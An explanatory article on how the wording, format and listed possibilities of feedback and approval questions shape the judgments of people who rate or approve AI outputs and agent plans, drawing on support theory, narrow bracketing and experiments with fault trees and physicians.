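# Designing feedback questions that counteract narrow framing in people who oversee AI

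## How the question put to an overseer can narrow the judgment

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means having people check an AI system's outputs or plans. Developers train models on people's judgments, and companies that use AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little direction) ask staff to approve an agent's actions before it takes them. An overseer is a person who rates, compares, approves or rejects an AI system's outputs or plans, and feedback elicitation is the process of obtaining that person's judgment. The wording of the question, the format of the answer, the information shown and the moment of asking all change people's answers. It is harder to tell whether designers can choose these details to make the answers more accurate. The evidence on this comes from psychology, medicine, intelligence analysis and, more recently, research on AI.

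Suppose an agent has to clean up a company's customer database. It proposes to merge records that look like duplicates, delete customers who have bought nothing for two years, and put all addresses into one format. A reviewer reads the plan and sees one question below it, "Approve?", with yes and no buttons.

The question is fair, but much of what bears on the answer is not on the screen, so a reviewer can conscientiously read the three steps, find each one sensible, and still miss it. The agent could have archived inactive customers instead of deleting them, or tried the merge on a copy first. The company also has goals that it did not mention in its request, such as keeping sales records for the tax authorities. Some consequences appear only later. If the agent merges two records and only one showed that the customer had refused marketing emails, the company may soon email someone who told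 it to stop. A deleted customer may make a warranty claim in the spring.

The plan may still be sound. Perhaps the finance department keeps its own records and the warranties last a year. But a reviewer who never thinks of these things will approve the plan whether or not it is sound.

### Ratings, comparisons and approvals

Approval is one of three usual forms of feedback. The other two are ratings, in which the overseer scores a single output, say from 1 to 7, and pairwise comparisons, in which the overseer picks the better of two outputs. A comparison shows the overseer an alternative, but one that somebody else has chosen. If both database plans delete the inactive customers, the overseer still isn't shown the option of archiving them.

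The form of the question also affects the answer. People sometimes choose A over B and then give B the higher score. Psychologists documented this reversal in 1971, and Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) apply it to AI training in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*. They also examined two existing sets of human feedback. Removing the least consistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. The effect is large, but it doesn't show that narrow questions caused the inconsistency, and Ghafouri and colleagues accept that raters probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better than another.

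Approval is the hardest judgment to make because the action has not happened yet. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, point out that approvers must assess each step as an expert would, keep track of the whole plan and foresee its consequences, often while using the agent for their own work. Agents ask for approval so often that users stop paying close attention, which the literature calls approval fatigue. Mitchell and colleagues add that experienced programmers tend to treat an agent's plan as a faithful account of what the agent will do. In the database case, an overseer who did this would check the words "merge duplicates" without asking how the agent recognises a duplicate.

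Comparisons also matter because they are the usual data for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on a reward learned from people's judgments. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the classic method, which OpenAI used for InstructGPT. The developers first use examples to train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect people's comparisons of its answers to about 33,000 prompts and train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer people prefer. Finally, the language model answers about 31,000 more prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and training shifts the language model towards answers that score well, with a penalty for changing it too much. Developers in 2026 run many more stages, including training on mathematics and code that a program can check, so human comparisons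 are now one of several sources of training feedback.

The step from comparisons to a reward rests on a formula:

P(A preferred to B) = logistic(β(r(A) − r(B)))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of the two answers, and logistic(x) is 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into a probability. The parameter β measures how consistently people pick the answer with the higher reward. With β = 1, an answer wins half the time if the rewards are equal, 73% of the time if its reward is higher by 1, and 88% of the time if its reward is higher by 2. With β = 0, people choose at random. In training, the developers know which choices people made and look for the rewards that make those choices most probable.

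The formula contains only the difference between the rewards. A statistical review also titled *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) concludes from this that comparisons can't show how good anything is in absolute terms. If a rater compares two database plans that both delete records without a backup and prefers the tidier one, the comparison trains the reward model to favor tidiness but gives it no information about the missing backup.

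The formula also assumes that people's mistakes are random. Random mistakes average out over many comparisons, but an omission that most raters share does not. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, suggest that raters may neglect longer-term or cumulative consequences, though they base this on earlier work and did not test it on raters. Their remedy is to lower β for each comparison that a language model judges to be biased, so that it counts for less. It worked on data in which they had deliberately marked the biased answer as preferred, usually in three out of four comparisons. The method is useful when the judgments have already been collected and raters can't be asked again, but it cannot recover what a rater would have preferred after thinking of the archive.

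As Lambert's textbook explains, RLHF for language models usually scores a whole response as a single action, and that response does not determine which prompt comes next. In reinforcement learning for games, by contrast, a bad move leads to a bad position, and the loss eventually shows up in the score. With single-step scoring, a response's consequences can affect the reward only through the rater's judgment, which is another reason the rater's foresight matters so much.

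### Narrow framing

Psychologists and economists studied this kind of omission long before language models existed. *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1981) uses "decision frame" for a person's conception of the available acts, their possible outcomes and the conditions that connect the two. The frame depends partly on the person and partly on how the problem is presented. The paper's most relevant demonstration here is a pair of gambles.

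In one experiment, 150 students were given two decisions together and told to examine both before answering. The first was between a sure gain of $240 (A) and a 25% chance of gaining $1,000 (B). The second was between a sure loss of $750 (C) and a 75% chance of losing $1,000 (D). Most people like a sure gain and dislike a sure loss, so 84% chose A and 87% chose D. The combination of A and D was chosen by 73%, and only 3% chose B and C.

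Together, A and D give a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. B and C give a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750. The second pair is $10 better whether it wins or loses, so no preference for risk or safety can justify choosing the first. When Tversky and Kahneman offered another 86 people the two combined gambles, all 86 chose the better one.

A later study found the same effect, though it was somewhat weaker. Rabin and Weizsäcker, in *Narrow Bracketing and Dominated Choices* (2009), found that 28% of participants chose the worse pair when small amounts of real money were at stake, and about 60% did so with large imaginary amounts. Spelling out the combinations cut the error to 0% in the laboratory and 6% in a survey of the American public. But better presentation didn't always prevent the error, even when the problem was pure arithmetic. In another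 of their survey problems, the same treatment only reduced it from 50% to 29%, and they say they do not understand why.

Someone who picks A and D has clearly failed to combine the decisions correctly, but they didn't necessarily consider each one in isolation. They might have been careless or combined them badly. In *Revealing Choice Bracketing*, Ellis and Freeman (2020) built a test that could have refuted either the view that people consider decisions in isolation or the view that they combine them. Across three experiments, 40–43% of participants made choices that fitted the first view, and 0–15% made choices that fitted the second. The rest fitted neither, at least by a strict standard.

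Researchers use two overlapping terms to describe such results. *Choice Bracketing* (Read, Loewenstein and Rabin, 1999) defines narrow bracketing as making each of many choices in isolation, and broad bracketing as weighing the consequences of all of them together. Narrow framing is the looser term. *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (Kahneman and Lovallo, 1993) describes decision makers who treat each problem as unique, separating the current choice from future opportunities and judging a plan without looking at how similar plans turned out. For an overseer, narrow framing means judging an option by what is presented, without considering the alternatives, goals or consequences that also bear on it.

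In *Maps of Bounded Rationality* (2003), Kahneman attributes people's neglect of material within their reach to "the passive acceptance of the formulation given". People work on the problem as presented, and that problem and its immediate consequences come to mind far more easily than anything else. He gives the example of organ donation. In seven European countries that enrol everyone who does not object, 97.4% of people on average were donors; in four countries that ask people to sign up, 18% were. Other differences between the countries may explain part of the gap. An agent's plan resembles a default because it is the only option anyone has worked out, and any alternative would take the reviewer some effort. Unlike a true default, though, it takes effect only if the reviewer approves it.

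Overseeing an AI differs substantially from choosing between gambles. The students had every number they needed on the page, and somebody could fix their error by doing a sum for them. That wouldn't work for the database reviewer, because nobody has listed the other plans and the tax rule is in another department's files. Tversky and Kahneman expected that practical problems would be too complex for people to combine their options without computational aids, even if they wanted to. So the overseer's difficulty is probably worse than the students', and the cure less certain. Read and colleagues conclude that broad bracketing generally leads to better choices, but that narrower bracketing works better in some situations. Oversight could be one of them if, for example, a reviewer with forty plans to get through would otherwise spend the morning on remote possibilities in the first three.

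### Questions that might widen the view

Designers and researchers have tried several kinds of remedy. For the database plan they would look something like this:

- Listing possibilities: in place of "Could anything go wrong?", the reviewer gets a list of particular failures, such as a wrong merge, a lost email refusal or a broken link to the billing system.
- Asking for alternatives: the reviewer has to name another way of cleaning up the database, or a reason why the first verdict might be wrong.
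- Premortem: the reviewer assumes that the clean-up has already failed and explains why.
- Consequence prompts: a question or display directs the reviewer to what the plan would lead to, for instance how many customers with open warranties it would delete.
- Simulated outcomes: the reviewer sees what a simulation predicts will follow from the plan, and only then gives a verdict.

These remedies draw on different people's knowledge. A reviewer can learn about the tax rule from a list if whoever wrote the list knew of it. A premortem can bring up the rule only if the reviewer already knows it, but it may also reveal a danger specific to this company that no general list would include.

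### A better judgment or only a stricter one

Almost any of these questions will change some answers, so a change alone doesn't show that a question improves judgment. A reviewer who has just read a list of ten possible disasters may reject more plans simply because every plan, even a sound one, now looks risky.

In an invented example, a reviewer goes through 100 plans, 20 flawed and 80 sound. With the bare question "Approve?", the reviewer rejects 10 of the flawed plans and 8 of the sound ones. With a prompt about possible failures, the reviewer rejects 14 flawed plans and 24 sound ones. The last row adds a more successful prompt for contrast.

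| | Flawed plans rejected (of 20) | Sound plans rejected (of 80) | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Correct decisions (of 100) | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No prompt | 10 | 8 | 50% | 10% | 82 | 1.28 |
| Prompt | 14 | 24 | 70% | 30% | 70 | 1.05 |
| A more successful prompt | 14 | 8 | 70% | 10% | 86 | 1.81 |

The prompt in the middle row reduces overreliance (accepting faulty AI work) but increases underreliance (rejecting sound work). Correct decisions fall from 82 to 70. A prompt backfires when it leaves judgments less accurate than they would have been without a prompt.

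The last column shows discrimination, the ability to tell faulty work from sound work. It is based on a model in which the reviewer forms an impression of each plan's risk and rejects any plan whose impression passes some cut-off. Flawed plans look riskier on average than sound ones, but the two groups overlap. Strictness is the position of the cut-off. Discrimination, written d′, is the distance between the averages of the two groups, in units of their spread, so a d′ of zero would mean that the reviewer could not tell them apart. If the impressions in both groups follow bell curves of the same width, then d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false-alarm rate), where z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. Without the prompt, this gives 0 − (−1.28) = 1.28, and with it, 0.524 − (−0.524) = 1.05.

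With the prompt, the reviewer catches 4 more flawed plans but rejects 16 more sound ones, so the prompt is worth having if a missed flaw does more than four times as much harm as a needless rejection. That is quite plausible if the flaw would delete a database. The company would do better, though, to drop the prompt and tell the reviewer to be stricter. If the reviewer's discrimination stayed at 1.28 while false alarms rose to the same 30%, the reviewer would catch about 78% of the flawed plans, or between 15 and 16 of the 20, rather than the 14 caught with the prompt.

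A researcher who tests the prompt only on flawed plans will see the detection rate rise from 50% to 70%, which looks like a success, but will miss the false alarms. These show up only if the test also includes sound plans. The proportion of flawed plans matters too. If 5 plans in 100 were flawed and the rates stayed as they are in the table, the prompt would lead overseers to catch one more flawed plan and reject 19 more sound ones.

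## Theory: why listing possibilities changes a judgment

Listing possible failures can change a reviewer's answer even if the original question already covered all of them. Suleymanov (2025), in *Entropy Regularized Belief Reporting*, cites an experiment in which many people would pay more for insurance covering hospital stays for "any disease or accident" than for "any reason", although "any reason" includes diseases and accidents.

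Standard probability theory assigns probabilities to events, and an event stays the same however anyone words it. The theory therefore can't describe people whose judgments change when an event's possibilities are listed. In *Support Theory*, Tversky and Koehler (1994) assigned probabilities to descriptions of events instead. Most later explanations of why lists change judgments either build on their theory or try to correct it.

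### Support theory

The theory calls a described possibility a hypothesis. Each hypothesis A has a support, written s(A), which is the strength of the evidence that a person sees for it. Support can come from data, such as how many earlier clean-ups failed, or from a mere impression that this plan looks like a good one. If exactly one of two hypotheses must be true, the judged probability of A rather than B is A's share of their combined support:

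P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

Here A is the focal hypothesis, the possibility that the question asks about, and B is the alternative. Often B is just "not A", a residual that covers every possibility the question doesn't name.

If "the plan works" has a support of 6 for the reviewer of the database clean-up and "something goes wrong" has a support of 2, the reviewer judges the probability that the plan works to be 6/(6 + 2), or 0.75. Only the ratio matters, so supports of 60 and 20 would give the same probability.

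The rest of the theory deals with descriptions that have parts. Let A now be a general description, and let A1 and A2 be parts that don't overlap and together make up the whole of A. In the version that Rottenstreich and Tversky published in 1997,

s(A) ≤ s(A1 or A2) ≤ s(A1) + s(A2)

The left-hand inequality means that unpacking a general description into a list of its parts gives it at least as much support, and usually more. The right-hand inequality means that when people judge the parts one by one, the supports add up to at least as much as the support for the whole list.

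Suppose the form replaces "something goes wrong" with "data loss, a privacy leak, a broken report or some other failure". The last item makes the list cover the same event. If the list raises the support for failure from 2 to 4, the judged probability that the plan works falls to 6/10, or 0.60. A third form might give each of the four failures its own box and ask the reviewer to divide 100% among all five possibilities. If the separate supports for the failures are 2, 1, 1 and 1, they add up to 5, and the judged probability that the same plan works falls to 6/11, or about 0.55.

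The theory also applies in the other direction. A company that wanted more approvals could unpack success into "works the first time, or works after a small correction". If that raised the support for success from 6 to 8 while "something goes wrong" stayed at 2, the judged probability of success would be 0.80.

Turning a two-way question around, however, should make no difference. If a reviewer gives "works" 0.75, the formula gives "something goes wrong" 0.25. In *Revisiting Partition Priming in Judgement Under Uncertainty*, Ding and Feldman (2025) asked 603 Americans how likely five events were to happen and how likely they were not to happen, using two wordings of the questions. In nine of the ten cases, the two average answers added up to within four percentage points of 100%. But in *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, Idson, Krantz and colleagues found some two-way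 judgments that added up to more than 100% and others that added up to less, and they extended support theory to allow for both.

The theory predicts that when people judge three or more possibilities one at a time, their probabilities will add up to more than 100%. Each question makes one possibility the focal hypothesis and groups the others together, which reduces the support for those others. This pattern, in which people judge a whole as less likely than the sum of its separately judged parts, is called subadditivity. In superadditivity, people judge the whole as more likely than that sum.

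### Strong explanations and their neglected rivals

The size of the excess depends on the evidence. In *The Enhancement Effect in Probability Judgment*, Koehler, Brenner and Tversky (1997) gave 60 people two crime stories, an embezzlement and a murder. Each story had four suspects, exactly one of them guilty, and each participant judged two of the four. At first, the average probabilities of guilt for the embezzlement suspects added up to 1.67. The participants then read more evidence, which made all four look more suspicious, and the total rose to 1.94. In the murder case, the total rose from 1.43 to 1.81, even though one suspect now had an alibi.

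No evidence can make all four suspects more likely to be the one culprit. Koehler and colleagues call this rise in the total the enhancement effect, and they trace it to the way people treat the residual. Let w be the fraction of its parts' combined support that a residual keeps when a question lumps them together. Their model is

w = 1 − β·s(A)

where β is a positive number. The stronger the case against one suspect, the less people bother to break "somebody else did it" down into three particular people, and the smaller w becomes.

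An overseer judging an explanation is in much the same position. Suppose an agent investigates the duplicates in a customer database and reports that a faulty import caused them. If it presents plenty of evidence for the import, the overseer may treat all the other causes as one vague possibility, even if the same evidence fits some of them equally well. Naming those causes on a form will probably help only in part. In another experiment by Koehler and colleagues, people judged how likely it was that a student was majoring in each of four social sciences. Their probabilities for the four subjects totaled about 1.63 on average, instead of 1, when the question left the other three subjects unnamed, and 1.43 when it named them.

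To find out how much each rival loses, Brenner and Koehler (1999), in *Subjective Probability of Disjunctive Hypotheses*, asked 186 students at a Canadian university about the five films nominated for the 1998 Best Picture Oscar. One group divided 100% among all five and gave *Titanic* 56% on average. Another group judged *Titanic* first, gave it 77%, and only then divided the rest among the other films. Brenner and Koehler describe the difference with a separate "local weight" for each rival:

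s(not A) = w(B, not A)·s(B) + w(C, not A)·s(C) + …

Here w(B, not A) is the fraction of rival B's support that remains when B is part of the residual "not A". Against *Titanic*, the four rivals had weights between 0.35 and 0.47, so they counted for less than half as much as when people judged all five films together. Against *The Full Monty*, an outsider that the first group had given 7%, the rivals kept 83% of their combined support. The same pattern appeared in five of the six sets of judgments that Brenner and Koehler collected. In the sixth, on the popularity of college subjects, their tests gave conflicting results.

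They also found some evidence that the strongest rival loses the most. People who consider why *L.A. Confidential* might not win may reflect that gritty crime films rarely win. That reason supports the other four films equally, and it can distract from *Titanic*'s particular strengths. Likewise, an overseer can find good reasons to doubt the import explanation without getting closer to the real cause. If the form names a likely cause, the overseer can at least weigh the evidence for it.

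Asking about frequencies is another possible remedy. Tversky and Koehler found less subadditivity when people judged how often something happens than when they judged its probability. But when Brenner and Koehler asked how many students majored in each of four subjects, people's first estimates still added up to 137%.

These weights don't measure attention. Brenner and Koehler point out that someone judging *Titanic* may not think of another film, yet still give it a few per cent when asked about it directly. So designers can't tell from a low weight whether overseers forgot a possibility or thought of it and dismissed it.

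### Adding to the picture or replacing it

*Diversity Effects in Subjective Probability Judgment*, by Hadjichristidis, Geipel and Gopalakrishna Pillai, describes support theory's two explanations for the extra support that a list receives. The first is recall, meaning that a list reminds people of possibilities they had not thought of. For example, people judging the probability that a trial will not end in a guilty verdict may think only of an acquittal until the question mentions a hung jury. The second is salience, meaning that listing an item makes it count for more even if the person had already thought of it.

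The difference affects what the form should list. If lists work through recall, the form should contain the failures that reviewers tend to forget, because listing obvious ones will achieve nothing. If they work through salience, even a list of obvious failures will make reviewers more worried without teaching them anything. A designer could test this by listing only failures that reviewers name without help. If their judgments still change, recall can't be the whole explanation.

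Both explanations assume that the listed items add to whatever the person already had in mind, but they might replace it instead. Sloman and colleagues proposed this in 2004, after finding that people judged death from "pneumonia, diabetes, cirrhosis, or any other disease" to be less likely than death from "a disease", a result that the left-hand inequality of support theory rules out. They suggest that people take "a disease" to mean the typical diseases, and the longer description to mean mainly the three it names.

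A form meant to make the reviewer of the database plan more careful could likewise make them less careful. Suppose it asks about "a power cut during the merge, a damaged keyboard setting or any other failure". The reviewer thinks about power cuts and keyboards, finds them far-fetched, and never considers lost records. The support for failure falls from 2 to 1, and the judged probability that the plan works rises from 0.75 to 6/7, or 0.86.

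This account predicts that listing typical failures should not change the judged probability of failure, because people would have thought of them anyway. Listing unusual failures should lower that probability if they seem less likely than the failures they displace, and raise it if they seem more likely. So the failures worth listing on a form are those that few reviewers would think of but that seem quite likely once mentioned.

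The examples also need to differ from one another. In one question, Hadjichristidis and colleagues asked Italians how likely a businessman was to travel to "Warsaw, Budapest, Prague, or some other European city". Other participants saw a list with Warsaw, Marseilles and Helsinki. The two lists matched in how typical and how likely the cities were. Over four experiments with 1,115 people, varied examples led to higher judgments overall than similar ones. One possible reason is that scattered cities bring more of Europe to mind than three eastern cities do. If that is right, "lost records, a privacy leak or a broken report" should make a reviewer consider more kinds of failure than "lost records, a damaged backup or a failed restore". However, Hadjichristidis and colleagues don't regard the reason as settled. People may just be judging how well the examples represent the whole category.

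### The pull towards equal shares

Sometimes the number of possibilities a question suggests affects the answer more than what those possibilities are. Fox and Rottenstreich (2003), in *Partition Priming in Judgment Under Uncertainty*, compared two questions about next week's weather. Asking how likely Sunday is to be hotter than every other day suggests two cases, that Sunday is the hottest or that it isn't. Asking how likely it is that the week's hottest day will be Sunday suggests seven, one for each day. People who know nothing about the forecast might start from 1/2 with the first wording and 1/7 with the second. Answers in the study leaned towards the figure suggested by the wording.

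This effect is called partition dependence because the answer depends on how the question divides up the possibilities. In *Partition–Edit–Count*, Fox and Levav describe a simple procedure that would produce it. People divide the possibilities into interchangeable cases, cross out any that the information excludes, count the rest, and report the share of them that fits the question.

In a common model, which Clemen and Ulu (2008) tested in *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables*, the answer is a mixture of equal shares and the person's reading of the evidence:

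judged probability = k·(1/n) + (1 − k)·e

Here n is the number of boxes on the form, e is the probability that the person would give on the evidence alone, and k is the weight on equal shares. Suppose k is 0.5 and e is 0.10 for the failure of the database plan. With two boxes, one of them for failure, the judged probability of failure is 0.25 + 0.05, or 0.30. With five boxes, one of them for failure, it is 0.10 + 0.05, or 0.15. If four of the five boxes are for failures, the total judged probability of failure is 0.40 + 0.05, or 0.45.

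| Boxes on the form | Judged chance of failure |
|---|---|
| Works; fails | 0.30 |
| Works in four different ways; fails | 0.15 |
| Works; fails in four different ways | 0.45 |

A designer could produce any of these figures without telling the reviewer anything about the plan, and could easily do so by accident. All three are also too high if the evidence-based figure of 0.10 is right.

Expertise reduces this bias but doesn't remove it. Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, found that it shrank as people knew more about the subject but still appeared among leading experts in decision analysis, whose work includes asking other people for probabilities. They also conclude that neither recall, unclear categories, nor guesses about what the researcher wants to hear fully explains it. Suleymanov lists other professionals who have shown it, including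 doctors, attorneys, car mechanics and options traders. The options traders made consistent choices when they knew the odds but became partition dependent when they didn't.

The effect may be smaller than it first seemed. Ding and Feldman repeated four of Fox and Rottenstreich's studies and found the effect in three. The average estimated probability that Sunday would be the hottest day was 32% with the two-way wording and 27% with the seven-way wording. For a question about a job applicant, participants read parts of a recommendation letter and learned that the company would hire 10 of 100 applicants. The averages for the two wordings were 60% and 48%, respectively. Most of the effects were weaker than in 2003, and a question about which of 30 share prices would rise most showed no clear effect.

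In the fourth study, participants chose between a sure $10 and a $50 bet on IBM's share price. With the two-way wording, 21% chose the bet, compared with 24% with the other wording, a difference that could easily be chance. This matters for oversight because a reviewer who presses "Approve" is making a choice, without having to state a probability. The result is thin evidence that the layout of boxes may distort numbers on a form without affecting approvals, because there had been no clear effect on estimates about the same share price either, and participants' pay didn't depend on what they chose.

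Asking for a range instead of a single number doesn't solve the problem. *Partition Priming in Judgments of Imprecise Probabilities* reports the same dependence on how possibilities are listed when people gave a lower and an upper probability. Subtracting one answer from another looks more promising, because in the mixture model the term k·(1/n) is the same for every answer on forms with equal numbers of boxes, so it cancels out. Clemen and Ulu used a related property of the model to design a correction for analysts, and their preliminary evidence suggests that it reduces the bias.

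Equal shares and support theory are easier to reconcile than they look. Suleymanov assumes that a person has an underlying probability π(E) for each box E and reports

π(E)^λ / (the sum of π^λ over all the boxes)

With λ = 1, the person reports the underlying probabilities exactly, and with λ = 0, every box gets an equal share. At λ = ½, an underlying 0.10 chance of failure is reported as 0.25 on a two-box form, and as 0.14 if the other 0.90 is split evenly among four boxes for success. These figures are close to the mixture model's 0.30 and 0.15, but the formula is support theory with s(E) = π(E)^λ. For any λ between 0 and 1, the parts together have more support than the whole.

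When Suleymanov applied this to earlier experimental data on coin flips, a single λ improved the fit overall but made it worse for some sets of boxes. The revised model fits well, using a different λ for each set because people may be surer of some divisions than of others. But the designer of a form that nobody has used yet doesn't know its λ, so can't calculate how far the answers will move.

### Judging from a few examples

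In another family of theories, people estimate a probability by thinking of examples and counting them. *The Bayesian Sampler* (2020) treats these examples as mental samples from all the ways things could turn out, so anything that makes an outcome easier to imagine also makes it seem more likely. In one of its illustrations, people gave a higher estimate for the number of words ending in "ing" in four pages of a novel than for the number with "n" as the second-to-last letter, even though every word ending in "ing" has "n" in that place.

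A few examples make poor evidence, so in this theory people also hedge towards the middle. *The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler* (2023), a later version, has the formula

judged P = (N/(N + 2α))·P + α/(N + 2α)

P is the probability the person would give after unlimited thought, N is the number of examples that come to mind, and α measures how strongly the person hedges. With N = 8 and α = 1, the judged probability is 0.8P + 0.1, so a 0.10 chance of failure becomes 0.18.

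If that failure is split into four kinds, each with a probability of 0.025, and people are asked about each separately, they give each 0.12, for a total of 0.48. In general, the total from M separate questions exceeds the judgment of the whole by (M − 1)·α/(N + 2α), which here is 3 × 0.1 = 0.30. A checklist that asked for separate probabilities of twenty rare failures would produce a total of 2.08, so the answers to such a checklist should not be added up. The excess shrinks if people think for longer. With 98 examples instead of 8, the total for the four kinds would exceed the judgment of the whole by only 0.03.

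For questions asked one at a time, this is the same as the mixture model, since 0.8P + 0.1 equals 0.8P + 0.2 × ½. The pull is towards one half because each question has two answers, yes and no. The sampling theory adds that the pull occurs because the person has little information. On this view, subadditivity is a side effect of sensible caution, and giving reviewers time and relevant cases would help more than warning them against bias.

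Sampling might also explain why unusual examples backfire. If each thought tends to lead to a similar one, a reviewer who starts from a power cut may think of other electrical problems next and run out of patience before considering lost records. A varied list would give the reviewer several starting points.

### Direction and accuracy

None of these theories takes into account the plan's actual chance of working. In the database case, unpacking "something goes wrong" moved the judgment from 0.75 to 0.60. If 60% of such plans work, the list made the judgment exactly right. If 90% work, the list doubled the error, from 15 percentage points to 30, and the most accurate of the three judgments was the 0.86 that came from considering power cuts and keyboards. The list improves the judgment only if fewer than 67.5% of such plans work, so a designer needs to know roughly how often they succeed to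 tell whether it helps.

Checking that the answers add up does not show whether they are accurate. If separate judgments of four suspects total 1.94, some of them must be too high. A form that makes people divide 100% among the suspects will remove the contradiction, but people may still assign most of the probability to an innocent person.

A list can shift a reviewer's judgments towards the true average without improving discrimination, the ability to tell good plans from bad ones. In support theory, the odds that a plan works are s(works)/s(fails). If a list doubles the support for failure for every plan, it halves all the odds. Judgments of 0.90, 0.75 and 0.50 become 0.82, 0.60 and 0.33, and the plans stay in the same order. A reviewer who approves anything above 0.70 will now reject the middle plan, but only because the list has made the reviewer stricter.

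To improve discrimination, a list has to raise the support for failure more in flawed plans than in sound ones. An item about customers who have refused marketing emails could do this if it prompts the reviewer to check how the merge treats those refusals. If the plan preserves them, the reviewer finds no problem and the support for failure stays at 2, but if the plan loses them, the support might rise to 6, lowering the judged probability that the plan works to 0.50. Support theory allows for this difference but can't predict it, because it takes the support for each hypothesis as given.

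## Experiments that list possibilities: probabilities and time estimates

Support theory explains why a list changes a judgment, but not whether the new judgment is better. Most experiments on lists don't show this either. If one group judges the chance of dying from "a disease" and another judges the chance of dying from any of several listed diseases, researchers can see that the list changed the answers. They also need the true figure to tell whether the answers became more accurate, and they usually didn't have it.

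### Branches missing from a fault tree

A fault tree is a diagram in which engineers sort the things that could go wrong with a system into branches. In *Facts vs. Fears*, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980) describe a 1978 experiment in which they showed college students a fault tree for a car that won't start. Some students saw the full tree, which had six named branches, such as the battery and the fuel system, with specific causes under each, and a seventh branch called "All Other Problems". Others saw a tree with three of the named branches missing. Both groups estimated how many of every 100 starting failures each branch caused. The researchers told all the students that the named branches probably didn't cover every possibility.

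Students who noticed the gap should have moved the missing share into "All Other Problems". The table shows the results when the branches for the starting system, the ignition system and mischief (such as vandalism) were missing. For the full tree, "everything else" is the sum of those three branches and "All Other Problems".

| Cause | Students, full tree (93 people) | Students, three branches missing (29) | Mechanics, full tree (13) | Mechanics, three branches missing (16) |
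|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26% | 43% | 41% | 48% |
| Fuel system | 19% | 31% | 10% | 23% |
| Engine | 8% | 12% | 5% | 7% |
| Everything else | 47% | 14% | 44% | 22% |

Students who saw the shorter tree assigned 14% to "everything else" instead of 47%, and spread most of the difference across the causes they could see. A third group of students, whose tree lacked the battery, fuel and engine branches, assigned it 23% instead of 61%. Professional mechanics with about 15 years' experience did somewhat better, but they still assigned "everything else" only half of what colleagues who saw the full tree gave the same causes. In a second study, people who saw a shorter tree also gave lower estimates of how often cars fail to start.

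Slovic and colleagues compared these answers with other people's answers rather than with a count of real breakdowns. The comparison may exaggerate the error, because the full tree divided the causes under "everything else" among four of its seven boxes, while the shorter tree put them in one of four. If people lean towards giving each box an equal share, some of the gap comes from the number of boxes.

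The answers of the mechanics who saw the full tree provide a rough check on accuracy. On batteries, the mechanics' figure was 41%, compared with 43% for the students with the shorter tree and 26% for the students with the full tree. But the students with the shorter tree were much further off on everything else. Across the four rows, their answers differ from the mechanics' by a total of 60 percentage points, compared with 30 for the students with the full tree. So the longer list probably made the students more accurate, though the evidence for this is the opinions of only 13 mechanics.

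Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, examined why people assign too little probability to the last branch. They asked people to think of causes for a fault and, separately, to sort causes into branches. They conclude that people do this mainly because the missing causes don't come to mind easily, and that doubt about which branch a cause belongs to can add to the problem.

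A form for the database clean-up that named three failures and ended with "other" would probably run into the same problem, with the reviewer giving "other" too little weight. The box is still worth having because it gives the reviewer somewhere to put a failure the designer forgot. But the students had such a box and a warning, and these weren't enough, so any likely failure the designer already knows of should have its own line.

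### When a higher estimate is a better one

In *Support Theory*, Tversky and Koehler found that people gave a higher probability to death from heart disease, cancer or other natural causes than to death from natural causes.

A higher estimate is an improvement only if people started too low. Slovic and colleagues describe another study, in which people learned that road accidents killed 50,000 Americans a year and then estimated the deaths from 40 other causes. Their typical estimate for diabetes was about 1,500, but the statistics showed about 39,000. For botulism, a rare form of food poisoning, they estimated 183, but the true figure was 2. In general they overestimated rare causes and underestimated common ones. A question that raised both estimates would have made the one for diabetes more accurate and the one for botulism less accurate.

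Designers of approval forms are likely to list rare and frightening failures because everybody wants to avoid them. Reviewers may already overestimate the probability of these failures, as people do with botulism. Listing them could still be justified if they would do enough damage, but not as a way to make the estimate more accurate.

### Physicians

Experts' probability estimates in their own field also depend on which possibilities are listed. In *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995) gave 59 junior doctors at Stanford a short description of a 22-year-old woman with pain in the lower right side of her abdomen. Half of them divided 100% among gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above", and gave "none of the above" 50% on average. The other half had a longer list, which also named appendicitis, a kidney infection and pelvic inflammatory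 disease. They gave these three diagnoses and "none of the above" a total of 69%, and gave gastroenteritis 16%, compared with 31% from the doctors with the short list.

Few doctors could have forgotten appendicitis, the textbook cause of pain in that place. So the longer list probably worked at least partly by leading doctors to give more weight to diagnoses they already knew. But the patient was fictional and had no correct diagnosis, so we can't tell whether 16% was a better answer than 31%.

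In another experiment, Redelmeier and colleagues described a 67-year-old man with a heart attack to 52 expert physicians in Tel Aviv and asked each to judge the probability of one outcome. The average estimates were 14% for dying in hospital, 26% for leaving hospital but dying within a year, 55% for living between one and ten years, and 69% for living longer. These add up to 164% rather than 100%, and all four were higher than the frequencies in the medical literature. Asking about one outcome at a time therefore produced estimates that were too high. No group judged all four outcomes together, so the experiment did not test how accurate physicians would be with the full list.

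Redelmeier and colleagues tested how listing possibilities affects a decision, which makes their result the most relevant to people who approve plans. They asked 148 medical students in Toronto whether they would order a CT scan of the head for a woman with a fever and a headache who was taking steroids for lupus. Half of the students read that many diagnoses were possible, "including sinusitis". The others read a list of five diagnoses that also included an infection inside the skull and a subdural hematoma, which is bleeding around the brain. In the first group, 20% recommended the scan, compared with 32% in the second.

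This result makes it harder to dismiss the effects of lists as a quirk of how people fill in percentages. It doesn't show that the second group decided better, since the extra scans might have found something or might have cost money and exposed patients to radiation for no benefit.

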